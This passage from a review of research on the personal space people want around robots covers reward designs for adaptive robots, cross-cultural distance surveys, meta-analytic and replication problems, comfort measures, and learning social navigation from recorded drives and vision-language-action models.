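Two of the 12 participants reacted to the robot in ways that didn't match their stated preferences. Participant 5 was content with the robot although its settings had ended up far from the ones he said he preferred. Participant 7 felt crowded although the robot was keeping further away than the distances she had stated. Mitsunaga and colleagues conclude from cases like these that people's true preferences are hard to measure.

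They may be right, but both cases can be explained without a preference that the person cannot report. Participant 5's case is the easier one to explain. A preference is the point someone likes best, and people can be happy some way from it. Someone who prefers his tea at 60 degrees will usually drink it at 50 without complaint. Participant 5 may also have been polite, or he may have cared little about any of the six settings and given a number only because somebody asked for one.

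Participant 7's complaint is harder to explain by indifference, because she was uncomfortable. Her discomfort may have come from something other than the distance. The robot was also adjusting how much it looked at her and how fast it gestured, and people who dislike a robot want more room when it stares.

Its arms may have mattered too. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. When it held its arms straight out, reaching 45 centimetres in front of its body, people stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away than when its arms were down. So someone could accurately state the distance she finds comfortable for a robot at rest, yet find that distance too short once it starts gesturing.

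The same experiment shows that comfort can change while the chosen distance stays the same. Each person experienced the robot's approach in a room 2.5 metres wide and in one 5 metres wide. Room size affected their comfort ratings and their pupils, but Gao and colleagues detected no effect on where people stopped the robot. A person's stated distance may therefore be accurate and still leave out much of what makes her feel crowded.

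These explanations fit participant 7 at least as well as the idea that she could not access her true preference. They also suggest asking about the whole encounter, with its particular speed, gaze and gestures, rather than about each setting separately. If she had then tried the robot once with her stated settings and once with the learned ones, without knowing which was which, her choice would have been better evidence of her preference than either number.

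If preferences are hard to measure, and people's stated preferences are therefore too unreliable to count against the robot, they are also too unreliable to count in its favour when 8, 7 and 10 people's distances land in the acceptable range. They would also be an unreliable basis for the reward's weights. The experiment could work only if the stated preferences were roughly right, and for most people they probably were. The 12 cases better support the conclusion that the robot's score can differ from a person's comfort, as it did for participant 3.

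### What later robots used instead

Some designers used a different unspoken signal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a wheeled robot that used the same learning method to adjust its distance, its speed and the way it spoke to someone doing exercises. Its reward was the number of exercises the person completed, with an allowance for tiredness. Exercises are easy to count, and getting the person to do them was the robot's purpose. But a person might do more exercises because the robot stood over her, so this reward measures her comfort no better than Mitsunaga's did.

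More recent systems use more direct signals from the body. Kushina and colleagues mention an industrial system from 2024 that changes a robot's behaviour according to pupil size. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned to pick up objects and put them down without hitting obstacles, using a reward decoded from a person's brain signals. It did much better than an arm that received only an occasional reward, and about as well as one with a detailed, hand-written reward function. This result does not carry over directly to personal space, because researchers can see whether an arm has hit an obstacle but cannot check in the same way whether a robot is standing at the right distance from someone.

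Patompak, Jeong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Proxemics for Personalized Human-Robot Social Interaction*, went back to asking. Their robot estimates two boundaries around each person: an inner one that it should not cross, and an outer one beyond which conversation becomes difficult. Its reward is a fraction:

R = k₁·ID / (k₂·UD + c)

ID is how good the interaction is, UD is how unacceptable the robot's position is, k₁ and k₂ are weights, and c is a constant that prevents division by zero. Unlike Mitsunaga's formula, this one has a separate term for what the person gains from having the robot nearby, so a robot cannot score well just by staying away.

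In simulation, the robot learned the correct map of everyone's personal space with no remaining error. The test was easy, however, because the simulated people followed the same kind of model as the robot, and the robot had to find only three numbers, one each for strangers, acquaintances and familiar people. It started at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the correct values were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. It could change each number in steps of 0.1, so it started only five steps away from the correct values. The model also contained fixed rules that gave women more room than men in several situations, and the robot could not unlearn them.

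Patompak and colleagues then tried the method with Pepper and five real people. Pepper asked each person a question about the distance, and the spoken answer supplied the reward, much as users' ratings do for chatbots. Pepper started too far from four people and too close to one, and ended between the two boundaries for all five. Five people are too few to estimate how often the method would work. But the three participants whom Mitsunaga and colleagues excluded could have taken part, since they were willing to say that they were uncomfortable.

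Pepper's reward also differed from Robovie's in how it treated unresponsive people. Pepper's was negative when the robot was too far away and people hardly reacted, whereas Robovie's was high when someone stood and watched without moving. Neither rule is safe in general. An unresponsive person may be out of earshot, content or frightened, and a robot that moves closer when it gets no response would make things worse for someone who is frightened.

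Repeated approaches by a real robot take time, so Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues (2024) used a virtual one in *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling*. On a tablet, people watched the virtual robot drive through the real room, fetch an object and come towards them, and they pressed a stop button when it reached the distance they found most comfortable. This is the stop-distance method built into a question-and-answer game.

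The system began with a neural network trained on 1,300 scenes that other people had rated, and adjusted it to each participant's choices. To save time, it picked the approach angles that differed most from the scenes already in its data. The adjustment cut the prediction error by 27% on average among 24 students. The button had only one meaning, so the system did not have to interpret movements as Robovie did. However, people did not always stop the virtual robot where they stopped the physical one, and the difference ranged from nothing to almost a metre, depending on the person. Nigro and colleagues could correct for much of it statistically, but a metre is a large error when the intended distance might be 80 centimetres.

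Gao and colleagues used the same distances for everyone instead of adapting to individuals. From the 41 people's stopping points, they calculated how far away a robot must stay so that an estimated 80% of people would not stop it. This distance ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres, depending on what the robot was doing with its arms. In a planning example, a robot with its arms stretched out could not come within 1.10 metres of a person unless it stopped on the way and moved its arms to a vertical position. A fixed boundary like this works even for someone who stands still, stares and says nothing. But it keeps the robot further away than many people would like, and about one in five would still want it to stop sooner.

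## Personal space across cultures

A robot has to choose how close to come to someone on its first approach, before it has any reactions to learn from. Engineers could set that distance according to the country where the robot works. This would make sense if people in different cultures prefer different distances on average, and if those differences apply to robots as well as to other people. Adjusting the distance to each visitor's nationality would make sense only if nationality were also a good predictor of an individual's preference.

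Hall expected personal space to differ greatly between cultures. He divided the world into contact cultures, where people stand closer and touch more, and noncontact cultures, where they stand farther apart and touch less. He placed southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world in the first group, and North America, northern Europe and Asia in the second. Much of the early evidence for this division was anecdotal or came from foreign students in the United States.

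### Preferred distances in 42 countries

The largest comparison, *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017), surveyed 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. The researchers sought ordinary community members rather than students, and recruited them through advertisements, personal contacts and visits to shopping centres. National samples ranged from 56 people in Romania to 614 in Croatia.

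Each participant looked at a drawing of two human figures above a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. They imagined being the figure on the left and marked how close the other figure could come while they still felt comfortable talking. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them. The drawing needed little translation, which made it practical in 42 countries, but the data are stated preferences rather than observed behaviour.

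Argentinians accepted strangers at the smallest average distance, about three quarters of a metre, and Romanians wanted the largest, between 1.3 and 1.4 metres. However, MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) points out that Romanians were among those willing to stand closest to people they knew well. Norwegians, Iranians and Czechs also came much closer to people they knew well. The correlation between the distances for strangers and for close relations was only 0.38, so engineers could not just scale one number per country to suit different relationships. They would have to decide whether people treat a robot as a stranger.

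Romania's place at the top of the ranking is also uncertain, because its sample was the smallest and only eight of the 56 Romanians were men.

Sorokowska and colleagues report 135.1 centimetres for strangers, 91.7 for acquaintances and 31.9 for close relations as overall averages, which fall into Hall's social, personal and intimate zones respectively. These figures are almost certainly not averages, because they match the intercepts of the paper's statistical models, which are the distances predicted when all predictors are zero. Here, that means the distances for a newborn in a country with an average temperature of 0 °C and a score of zero on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The standard error for strangers, 27 centimetres, is also far too large for an average of nearly 9,000 people on a scale 220 centimetres long.

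More realistic values for a country, such as an index of 0.8 and an average temperature of 15 °C, would lower the model's estimate for strangers to about 96 centimetres before accounting for the other predictors. The true average is therefore probably around a metre, which Hall would have classed as personal rather than social distance.

The models tested eight predictors: age, gender, temperature, population growth, the development index, favouritism towards one's own group, and two measures of infectious disease. Only three had statistically significant effects.

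| Comparison | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 10 °C warmer | 8 cm closer | no clear effect | 13 cm further |
| Women compared with men | 4 cm further | 3 cm further | no clear effect |
| Person 40 years older | no clear effect | 3 cm further | 3 cm further |

With 24 tests, about one would come out significant by chance. Only the link between temperature and distance from close relations survives a strict correction for this. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that people in cold countries may stand close to their partners for comfort, or that people in hot countries may keep their distance to avoid infection, but the data do not directly support either explanation. They had expected women to prefer smaller distances, as in most earlier research. The drawing did not show whether the approaching figure was a man or a woman, and women may have imagined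 a man.

Hall's division of cultures into contact and noncontact does not fit the ranking well. Argentina ranks where he would have expected, but Saudi Arabia, which he would have called a contact culture, was among the countries where people wanted the most distance from strangers.

### Do imagined distances match behaviour?

Psychologists call drawings and dolls projective measures when participants use them to stand for real people. In 1978 and 1983, the sociologist Leslie Hayduk, whose experiment on approaches from behind came up earlier, reviewed the methods for measuring personal space. He preferred tests with real people and doubted that projective measures were valid. *A Multimethod Assessment of Personal Space*, which discusses his 1978 review, describes inconsistent results from studies that compared the methods.

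However, some evidence suggests that distances chosen on a screen track real ones. *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances* used an online task in which people imagine being a figure in the middle of a circular room while another figure approaches. It cites correlations with real-life distance as high as 0.52 to 0.76, so at best the task accounts for a quarter to a bit more than half of the variation in real distances. These correlations also show only that people who choose larger distances on the screen tend to choose larger ones in person. If everyone in a country marked 30 centimetres too much on the drawing, the correlation within that country would not change, but the country would move up the ranking.

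The real-life distances in such comparisons may themselves come from people who know what the test is about. Researchers have found that stop-distances, silhouettes and marks on paper agree with one another, but that none of them correlates with the distance people keep when they do not know it is being measured. Schweigert, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing the Purpose of a Study on Personal Space Decreases Interpersonal Distance*, found that people who knew the purpose of a stop-distance test with real people let others come closer. People who are asked to mark three distances on a drawing will almost certainly guess the purpose.

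The choice of method can matter as much as the country. *The anisotropy of personal space* considers the stop-distance method the most reliable and valid, but notes that average distances range from about 35 centimetres in some studies to more than 120 in others. This range is wider than the gap between Argentina and Romania. An engineer who took one country's default distance from a drawing and another's from a stop-distance test could easily mistake the effect of the method for a cultural difference.

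The survey is good evidence that people in different countries answer the same question differently, but weaker evidence that they stand at different distances. The centimetre values on its scale are not safe to program into a robot.

### German and Arab participants with Nao robots

Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) used real robots in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*. They chose German and Arab participants partly because they expected a large difference between the two groups. According to the literature they cite on human conversation, the ideal distance is about 24 centimetres between two Arabs and about 51 centimetres between two European Americans.

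Twelve Arabs and 12 Germans, half of them women, took part. The robots were 56-centimetre-tall Naos, which were switched on but silent and motionless. In one task, participants imagined two robots having a friendly chat and placed the second at a suitable distance from the first. In the other, they imagined joining the conversation, so they placed the second robot and then themselves.

| Average distance | Arab participants | German participants |
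|---|---|---|
| Between two robots talking alone | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Between the robots, with the person present | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| Between the person and the robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

The two groups arranged the robots almost identically, as if the robots did not share their culture, and differed only in where they placed themselves. The 20-centimetre difference in the last row is in the expected direction and not far from the 27 centimetres in the human literature. However, both groups stood much further from the robots than that literature suggests people stand from each other.

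Eresha and colleagues report this gap as significant at p < 0.01. A simple comparison of the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value closer to 0.05 and is compatible with a true difference from almost nothing to about 40 centimetres.

In a follow-up with moving robots, two Naos chatted in gibberish, appeared to notice the participant, then walked up and said hello. They stopped at 65 centimetres, the Arab average, in one version and at 85, the German average, in the other. Twelve Arabs and 12 Germans, mostly the same people as before, experienced both versions and chose the one they preferred. In each group, six chose the closer robots and six chose the more distant ones.

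The robots may have been too strange for a 20-centimetre difference in distance to matter. Half the participants had not noticed the difference, some were unsettled by the gibberish, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them. Eresha and colleagues therefore looked at the people who had noticed the distance and were not distracted. Five of six Arabs preferred the closer version. Of seven Germans, four preferred the more distant version, two preferred the closer one, and one had no preference. Nine of the 12 choices therefore matched the person's own culture, but random choices would match at least that often about 7% of the time. The researchers also chose this subgroup after seeing the overall result.

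In this experiment, people's attitudes towards robots were a better guide than their culture to how close they wanted a robot to come. Before the robots approached, everyone filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots, and the two cultural groups scored almost the same. Whatever their culture, people who later preferred the closer version had scored lower on average (2.75) than those who preferred the more distant one (3.68).

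### Judging a robot that approaches a group

*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (Joosse, Poppe and colleagues, 2014), the other main comparison, was an online survey in which 181 people in China, Argentina and the United States judged pictures of a robot approaching a small group. In general, they wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate zone, as they would expect of a person. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, and the Argentinians' ratings resembled the Americans'.

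Hall's division, which makes Argentina a contact culture and China a noncontact one, predicts nearly the reverse. The result also differs from the 42-country survey, where Argentinians accepted the shortest distance from strangers. One explanation is that people do not apply their distances for human strangers to robots. Another is that participants were judging what was proper for a group they were looking at, whereas responses to the drawing were about what people would want for themselves. The national samples may also have differed in age or in experience with robots.

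Pictures are a reasonable way to compare groups, as film was in the Hertfordshire trials, but they cannot show whether someone would step back.

There is little evidence that cultural differences in personal space carry over to robots. Studies found one difference in the expected direction with motionless robots, no overall difference when similar robots walked and talked, and a different ordering of countries when they used pictures.

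### How much nationality reveals about one person

Even a reliable difference between group averages may not help much in predicting how far away one person will stand. In the experiment with motionless robots, the standard deviation was 20 centimetres for the Arab participants and 26 for the Germans, so distances varied within each group by about as much as the two averages differed. If the distances follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Arab participant would stand further away than a randomly chosen German about 27% of the time.

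If a robot guessed where each of these 24 people would stand using the overall average of 76 centimetres, its typical error would be about 25 centimetres. Using the average for each person's culture would reduce that error to about 23 centimetres, an improvement of only two centimetres even though the researchers had picked the two cultures for their contrast.

The 42-country survey supports the same conclusion. Judging by the precision of its estimate for age, the distance people wanted from a stranger typically differed from their own country's average by about 40 centimetres. National averages typically differed from the overall average by about 14 centimetres, judging by the gap between Argentina and Romania. On those rough figures, nationality accounts for about a tenth of the variation. A randomly chosen Romanian would still want more room than a randomly chosen Argentinian about six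 times out of seven, but few pairs of countries are so far apart. If two countries' averages differed by 20 centimetres, a random person from the country with the larger average would want more room than a random person from the other only 64% of the time.

These figures may understate the role of culture. Some of the variation within a country must come from people marking the drawing carelessly, and those errors largely cancel out in a national average. But people in different countries may also read the scale differently, which would exaggerate the differences between countries. When Hayduk later analysed series of stop-distance tests, a model in which each person had one stable preferred distance repeatedly failed to fit, while a model in which each preference developed from the previous one succeeded. If a person's preferred distance shifts from one moment to the next, their background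 can't predict it precisely.

### Cultural defaults and stereotypes

The case for a cultural default is that a robot needs some starting distance. A distance taken from north-eastern Americans in the 1960s is already a cultural default, and a hospital in Riyadh has no reason to prefer it to one measured locally. The default matters most at a first meeting, before the robot has adapted to the person.

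Choosing a default distance for each visitor by culture is risky, because the robot would have to infer that culture from a face, a name, a language or a headscarf. It would often be wrong, for instance about someone who grew up in Munich with Egyptian parents. Even if it identified her background correctly, it would probably misjudge the distance she prefers. Few people would notice a robot stopping 20 centimetres further away than they would like, but many would mind learning that it did so because of how they looked.

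The cultural categories are also crude. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about the roles, abilities and appearance they wanted in a robot. Preferences differed between cultures, but also among countries with similar cultural backgrounds. The survey did not cover distance, but its results suggest that "Arab" is too broad a category for configuring a robot.

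A hospital can avoid most of this by measuring what its own visitors want and using one starting distance for all of them, whatever their nationality. Individual visitors will still want different distances, which an average doesn't show. For example, a robot that stopped at the Arab average of 66 centimetres would be closer than about half of the Arab participants chose. To be no closer than four in five of them chose, it would have to stop at about 82 centimetres, nearly the German average. Allowing for differences within the group therefore moves the robot almost as far as switching to the German default would. After the first approach, the robot can adjust to each person, for instance by asking them, as Pepper did.

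National figures also go out of date. Sorokowska and colleagues collected their data in 2013, and preferred distances grew by about half worldwide during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Language models and national etiquette

Engineers might now ask a language model for local norms instead of measuring them. In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models judge everyday etiquette in 75 countries. They wrote about 2,600 short descriptions of social situations, based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian online guide to customs, and asked models whether the behaviour in each was acceptable. They sometimes gave the model the relevant rule, and sometimes only the country and a general value, such as respect for elders.

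When given the rule, the best models were right less than 82% of the time, compared with more than 95% for people. When given only the country and the value, the models fell below 60%, while people stayed above 90%. The models also did better on English-speaking countries than on the Global South. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to how a model would do today.

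The human benchmark is a more lasting limitation. The correct answers come from a guide to national customs, and nobody observed whether people follow them. A model could score 100% by learning the guide and still be wrong about where people stand, just as people's answers on a drawing can differ from their behaviour in a room. The guide also gives one rule per country, so a model scores well by treating everyone there alike.

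A more useful test for robot designers would have a model predict the distances that people in several countries keep when they do not know anyone is measuring. The test would score the predicted spread within each country as well as the average. A model that predicted 86 centimetres for every German would get the average in Eresha's experiment right but would be off by more than 20 centimetres for many of the participants.

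## What pooled studies show, and what distance leaves out

Most experiments on personal space around robots are too small to settle much on their own. In *How much distance do humans keep toward robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) combined 27 studies with 1,299 participants in a meta-analysis. The effects varied widely between studies, and the estimates were imprecise.

Wögerbauer and colleagues point out that pooling studies has yet to show a consistent pattern in how people's age, gender and familiarity with robots, or the robot's features, affect how much room people want. Individual studies do report such effects, and researchers still repeat some of these claims. Kushina and colleagues, for example, write that people often want more space from taller or more humanlike robots, though they also warn that the studies differ too much in task and measurement for comfortable distances to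 generalise.

A factor with an imprecise pooled estimate may still have an effect in some situations and not in others. For example, *Body Space in Social Interactions* (2014) found that people in virtual reality kept 61 centimetres away when a figure approached them but 33 centimetres when they approached it. In the experiments by Hecht and colleagues, it made no difference who approached.

### What pooling can and cannot repair

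A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies and gives more weight to the precise ones:

pooled effect = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here e is the effect a study found, such as how much further people stay from a tall robot than from a short one. The weight w is usually 1 divided by the square of the study's standard error. Suppose one study finds a difference of 10 centimetres with a standard error of 5, and another finds 30 with a standard error of 10. Their weights are 0.04 and 0.01, so the pooled effect is 14 centimetres, with a standard error of about 4.5. If the studies differ by more than chance would explain, analysts usually allow for the extra variation, which makes the weights more equal and the pooled effect less certain.

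Pooling therefore reduces the chance error in small studies. It can also work despite some differences in measurement. If one team measures from the robot's centre and another from its front edge, their distances will differ by a constant amount, which cancels out when each team compares two conditions.

The offset does not cancel out if it changes between conditions. When a robot holds its arms down in one condition and stretches them out in the other, a team measuring from its centre and a team measuring from its hands can find opposite effects. Weighting the studies differently cannot fix this. Pooling also can't recover unpublished results or make answers to different questions comparable. Some published results were incomplete too, and Leichtmann and Nitsch explain in the notes to their data that they had to obtain some information by email or estimate it from figures and text.

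### Small samples and flexible analysis

Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) later concluded in *Crisis Ahead?* that research on human–robot interaction probably has the same problems that led to psychology's replication crisis, in which many well-known findings failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments.

The median study in the personal-space review had 37 participants. Effects in social psychology are typically small, with an average correlation of about 0.21. A study of 37 people would detect a correlation of that size only about a quarter of the time. With that many people, a correlation must be at least 0.33 to be statistically significant, so a study that did detect the effect would exaggerate it by half or more. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 175 people.

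This problem is worst when studying differences between people, such as personality or attitudes to robots. Experiments need fewer participants when everyone experiences every condition, because each person's behavior in one condition is compared with their own behavior in the others.

Flexible analysis makes chance findings more common. A researcher who runs five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. In the personal-space literature, Leichtmann and Nitsch found studies that tested many predictors, or controlled for other variables without a theoretical reason. It was sometimes unclear whether the researchers had reported every result. Many studies also lacked a clear concept of personal space. Elsewhere in the field, researchers have used their own questionnaires without reporting evidence that the questionnaires measure what they are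 supposed to.

Few teams have tried to repeat robot experiments, but the early results are discouraging. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team that doubted its own study of 42 people and ran three larger versions, with 140, 200 and 396. Most of the original results did not reappear, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. Another replication, with 107 people and a humanoid robot, found no significant effect of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that will please. People may therefore not worry about being polite to a robot when they rate it, though they could still want to please the researchers.

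Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, tried to avoid some of these problems by registering their plan in advance and testing 72 people. A factory robot approached each person in corridors of different sizes, with and without a memory task to keep them busy. Neither corridor size nor the memory task had a significant direct effect on the distance people found comfortable. But people felt more aroused and less in control in smaller corridors and during the memory task, and those feelings were associated with larger distances. The researchers interpret this as an indirect effect, but the evidence is weaker than it would be for a direct effect because they did not assign people's feelings at random.

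### Do the comfort questions measure one thing?

Two experiments at laboratories of the engineering company Bosch allowed a direct comparison of several common questions. Forty people in Germany and 40 in California stood in a mock corridor while a robot travelling at 0.6 metres per second either stopped 50 to 110 centimetres in front of them or passed 20 to 60 centimetres to one side. After each run, they rated their discomfort, how safe the situation felt, whether the robot had moved as they expected, how acceptable its motion was, and whether it had come too close.

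A 2023 analysis found that the answers were generally correlated, with coefficients between 0.42 and 0.81. Ratings also tended to improve with distance. But answers to some of the questions conflicted. When the robots drove past, people were less likely to judge a boxy transport robot 1.05 metres tall as too close than a telepresence robot 1.59 metres tall with a live face on its screen, yet they felt less safe with the transport robot. Both differences were statistically significant, at about half and a third of a standard deviation respectively.

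A designer choosing between these robots would therefore pick a different one depending on the question. The questions are clearly not interchangeable, even though the comparison isn't clean. The Germans saw only the transport robot and the mostly American group in California saw only the telepresence robot, so the groups may have understood the questions differently.

The researchers suggest combining the questions into one score. Its internal consistency, a measure of how strongly the answers correlate, ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 out of 1, which is fairly high. But answers can correlate without measuring the same thing, as height and weight do. Averaging them would also hide the disagreement between safety and closeness, which a designer would want to know.

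The same thing can happen in a meta-analysis. If one study compares these robots using questions about closeness and another uses questions about safety, their effects will point in opposite directions. The pooled effect might then be close to zero, and readers could wrongly conclude that the choice of robot makes no difference.

### A humanoid with its arms out

Better questions would not help if researchers were relating the answers to the wrong property of the robot's approach. Gao and colleagues tested this possibility in CALM, their experiment in which people used a mouse to stop the humanoid. The robot always walked at 0.4 metres per second but held its arms in one of four positions. All 41 people experienced each position in both rooms.

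The table gives averages over the two rooms. The researchers measured distance from the robot's centre to the centre of the person's chair. The third column subtracts the arms' reach to show how the distance to the robot's nearest part changed.

| Reach in front of the body | Average stopping distance | Distance minus reach | Comfort (out of 7) | Distance at which 80% would not yet have stopped it |
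|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 64 cm | 64 cm | 4.2 | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 72 cm | 47 cm | 3.5 | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 78 cm | 43 cm | 3.4 | 126 cm |
| 45 cm | 98 cm | 53 cm | 3.0 | 147 cm |

When the robot's arms were out, people wanted more room between themselves and its centre, but they let its nearest part come closer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the robot's extra length from that of its posture. Much of the extra distance at full reach could be people making room for the arms.

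But neither measure of distance stayed constant across the four postures, so people were not simply keeping a fixed distance from the robot's body or from its nearest part. The participants' knees may have kept the robot's body away but left room for its hands, or participants may have been responding to what a robot with outstretched arms might do next.

The comfort ratings are more informative, because people gave them after choosing the distance themselves. They stopped the robot further away when its arms were fully extended than when its arms were down, but still rated the approach more than a point lower, so the extra distance did not make up for the posture. The ratings partly reflect the choice of questions, since one of the five items asked directly whether the robot's posture was intimidating.

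When asked afterwards what had influenced their decisions to stop the robot, 39 of the 41 people chose distance and 35 chose speed, although the speed had been the same every time. Speed may still have mattered, since they might have let a slower robot come closer. But they had no chance to compare speeds, so their answers could also reflect a plausible theory about what makes people uncomfortable around robots, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

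### Speed and time to collision

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, did vary the speed. Thirty-two people each walked five times towards a wheeled robot in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. The robot drove at 1.4 metres per second for half of them and 2.8 for the other half. An operator steered it past them by remote control, though the participants believed it was driving itself. They rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

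The researchers related the ratings to six properties of each encounter. One was the projected time to collision, which is roughly how soon the robot and the person would collide if both kept moving as they were. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second towards a robot two metres away has about 0.7 seconds to react if the robot is moving at the lower speed, but 0.5 seconds at the higher speed, even though the distance is the same.

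| Property of the encounter | Distance correlation with comfort | p |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| Minimum distance | 0.219 | < 0.011 |
| Robot's speed | 0.214 | < 0.001 |
| Distance when time to collision was shortest | 0.196 | 0.033 |
| Sideways distance when passing | 0.167 | 0.132 |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | 0.732 |

Distance correlation measures the strength of any kind of relationship between two variables, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, but not its direction. The "distance" in the name is not physical distance.

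Time to collision had the strongest relationship, but all six relationships were modest, and its lead over minimum distance is too small to show that it is the better measure. The researchers treated the 158 trials as independent, although they came from only 32 people. Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one, a difference that would no longer be statistically significant if about half the variation in ratings came from differences between people.

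Other work makes an effect of speed more believable. *Interaction Spaces Between Human and Mobile Autonomous Systems*, a project funded by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, ran five experiments in virtual reality, in a laboratory and in the field. The robot's size and speed consistently affected both the minimum distance people found comfortable and how uncomfortable they felt.

Jafari and colleagues also built three simple rules to predict whether people would rate an encounter as comfortable, meaning a 4 or 5. The table compares these rules with a program that always predicts comfort.

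| Rule for predicting comfort | Correct out of 145 | Comfortable trials identified | Uncomfortable trials identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance of at least 1 m | 82 | 47 of 95 | 35 of 50 |
| Time to collision of at least 0.7 s | 72 | 32 of 95 | 40 of 50 |
| All six properties combined | 96 | 64 of 95 | 32 of 50 |
| Always comfortable | 95 | 95 of 95 | 0 of 50 |

The combined rule was right on only one more trial than the program that ignores the robot, but it is more useful because it identifies most of the uncomfortable trials. When it predicted comfort, people were comfortable 78% of the time, compared with 49% when it did not. The researchers chose its weights using the same data they tested it on, so it would probably do worse with new people. These results suggest that comfort depends on more than distance, but they don't yet give engineers a reliable replacement for it.

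### Learning from the wrong variable

Engineers who assume that the norm is a distance will record distances and train a model to predict them. If the robot's speed, posture and timing also matter, the model will treat their effects as noise.

Suppose a robot learns from people who stop it at the average distances in CALM, but its designers do not record the position of its arms. If its arms were down in nine of every ten approaches and fully extended in the tenth, it will learn a distance of about 68 centimetres. If each posture was equally common, it will learn a distance of about 81 centimetres. People's norm is the same in both cases, and only the mix of postures differs. More data would make either estimate more precise, but neither distance is right for either posture.

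The error could also lead researchers to misjudge people. Someone who stops a robot at 64 centimetres on one occasion and 98 on another may be following a consistent rule about something the researchers did not measure. To them, she may seem to have no stable norm or to be unable to report it. In CALM, arm position accounted for about a quarter of the variation left after allowing for each person's own average.

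Posture still mattered much less than the differences between people. Judging by the published standard errors, people's stopping distances for the same posture typically varied by nearly half a metre, more than the 34 centimetres between the two extreme postures. A model that included posture but ignored the individual would often mispredict the stopping distance.

### A fixed distance as a default

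Despite these results, robots may not need a more complicated rule. In the Bosch experiments, as in those by Neggers and colleagues, greater distances generally improved people's ratings, whichever robot they saw. In the corridor experiment by Jafari and colleagues, comfort rose sharply up to about half a metre and then levelled off. A robot that keeps its distance will therefore avoid much of the discomfort, even if its designers don't know exactly what causes it. People can also choose about the same distance when a robot's behaviour changes, as they did when Lehmann and colleagues changed the timing of their small robot's gaze and backward lean.

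A fixed distance also has a statistical advantage. Researchers can estimate one number reasonably well from a few dozen people. A model with speed, posture, timing and curvature gives them many more ways to find patterns that are due to chance, as happened in much of the earlier literature.

It is difficult to choose a single distance limit. Gao and colleagues considered a robot that kept to the 88-centimetre limit for lowered arms whatever its posture. With its arms fully extended, it could approach to 1.10 metres without breaking the rule, but an estimated 36% of people would already have stopped it. A limit of 1.47 metres would suit about 80% of people in every posture they tested. But the robot's hands would then be roughly a metre from the centre of the chair, and the person would have to lean forward to take anything from it. Some participants in the Hertfordshire trials complained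 of having to do this.

CALM also tested only one slow speed, so even 1.47 metres may not be enough for a robot moving several times faster. A fixed distance is easier to defend if the designers also limit the robot's speed and make it lower its arms before it approaches. They should still record its speed, posture and timing on each approach, so that a later model might learn why people stop it at different distances, if they continue to do so.

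## Teaching robots social navigation from demonstrations, ratings and vision-language models

A robot that keeps its distance and lowers its arms can still cut into a queue or spoil somebody's photograph. Nobody has written down all such rules, so engineers try to have robots learn them. They can train a robot to imitate recordings of people driving it, or to favour the paths people choose for it. They can also ask a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) which path would be polite.

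### Imitating recorded drives

Several recent projects use SCAND, a collection of recordings of people steering robots by remote control through real crowds. An imitation model receives the camera image and a goal, and learns to output the path the operator took. The operator doesn't have to state any norm, so the recordings can contain habits that nobody would mention in a questionnaire, such as how early to start moving aside.

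But each recording shows only one path, not the reason for it. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, point out that the path also reflects joystick noise, delays and the operator's biases, and may not have been the best available. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAction-SocialNav*, note that several actions can be equally acceptable in one scene, which a single recorded path cannot show.

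A model can also copy the paths without learning what mattered to the operator. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OmniVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and goals directly into movements. They replaced pedestrians in SCAND images with objects such as bins and traffic cones in the same positions. The model's paths did not differ systematically between people and objects. It responded mainly to an obstacle's contrast with the background, and took a wider detour around the same pedestrian when the researchers raised that contrast.

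OmniVLA did contain the missing information, since simple classifiers could use its internal activity to tell people from objects, but the distinction had no systematic effect on the robot's path. This is almost the reverse of a tacit norm, such as the rule that the visitor in the hospital corridor follows but cannot state.

### Choosing between paths

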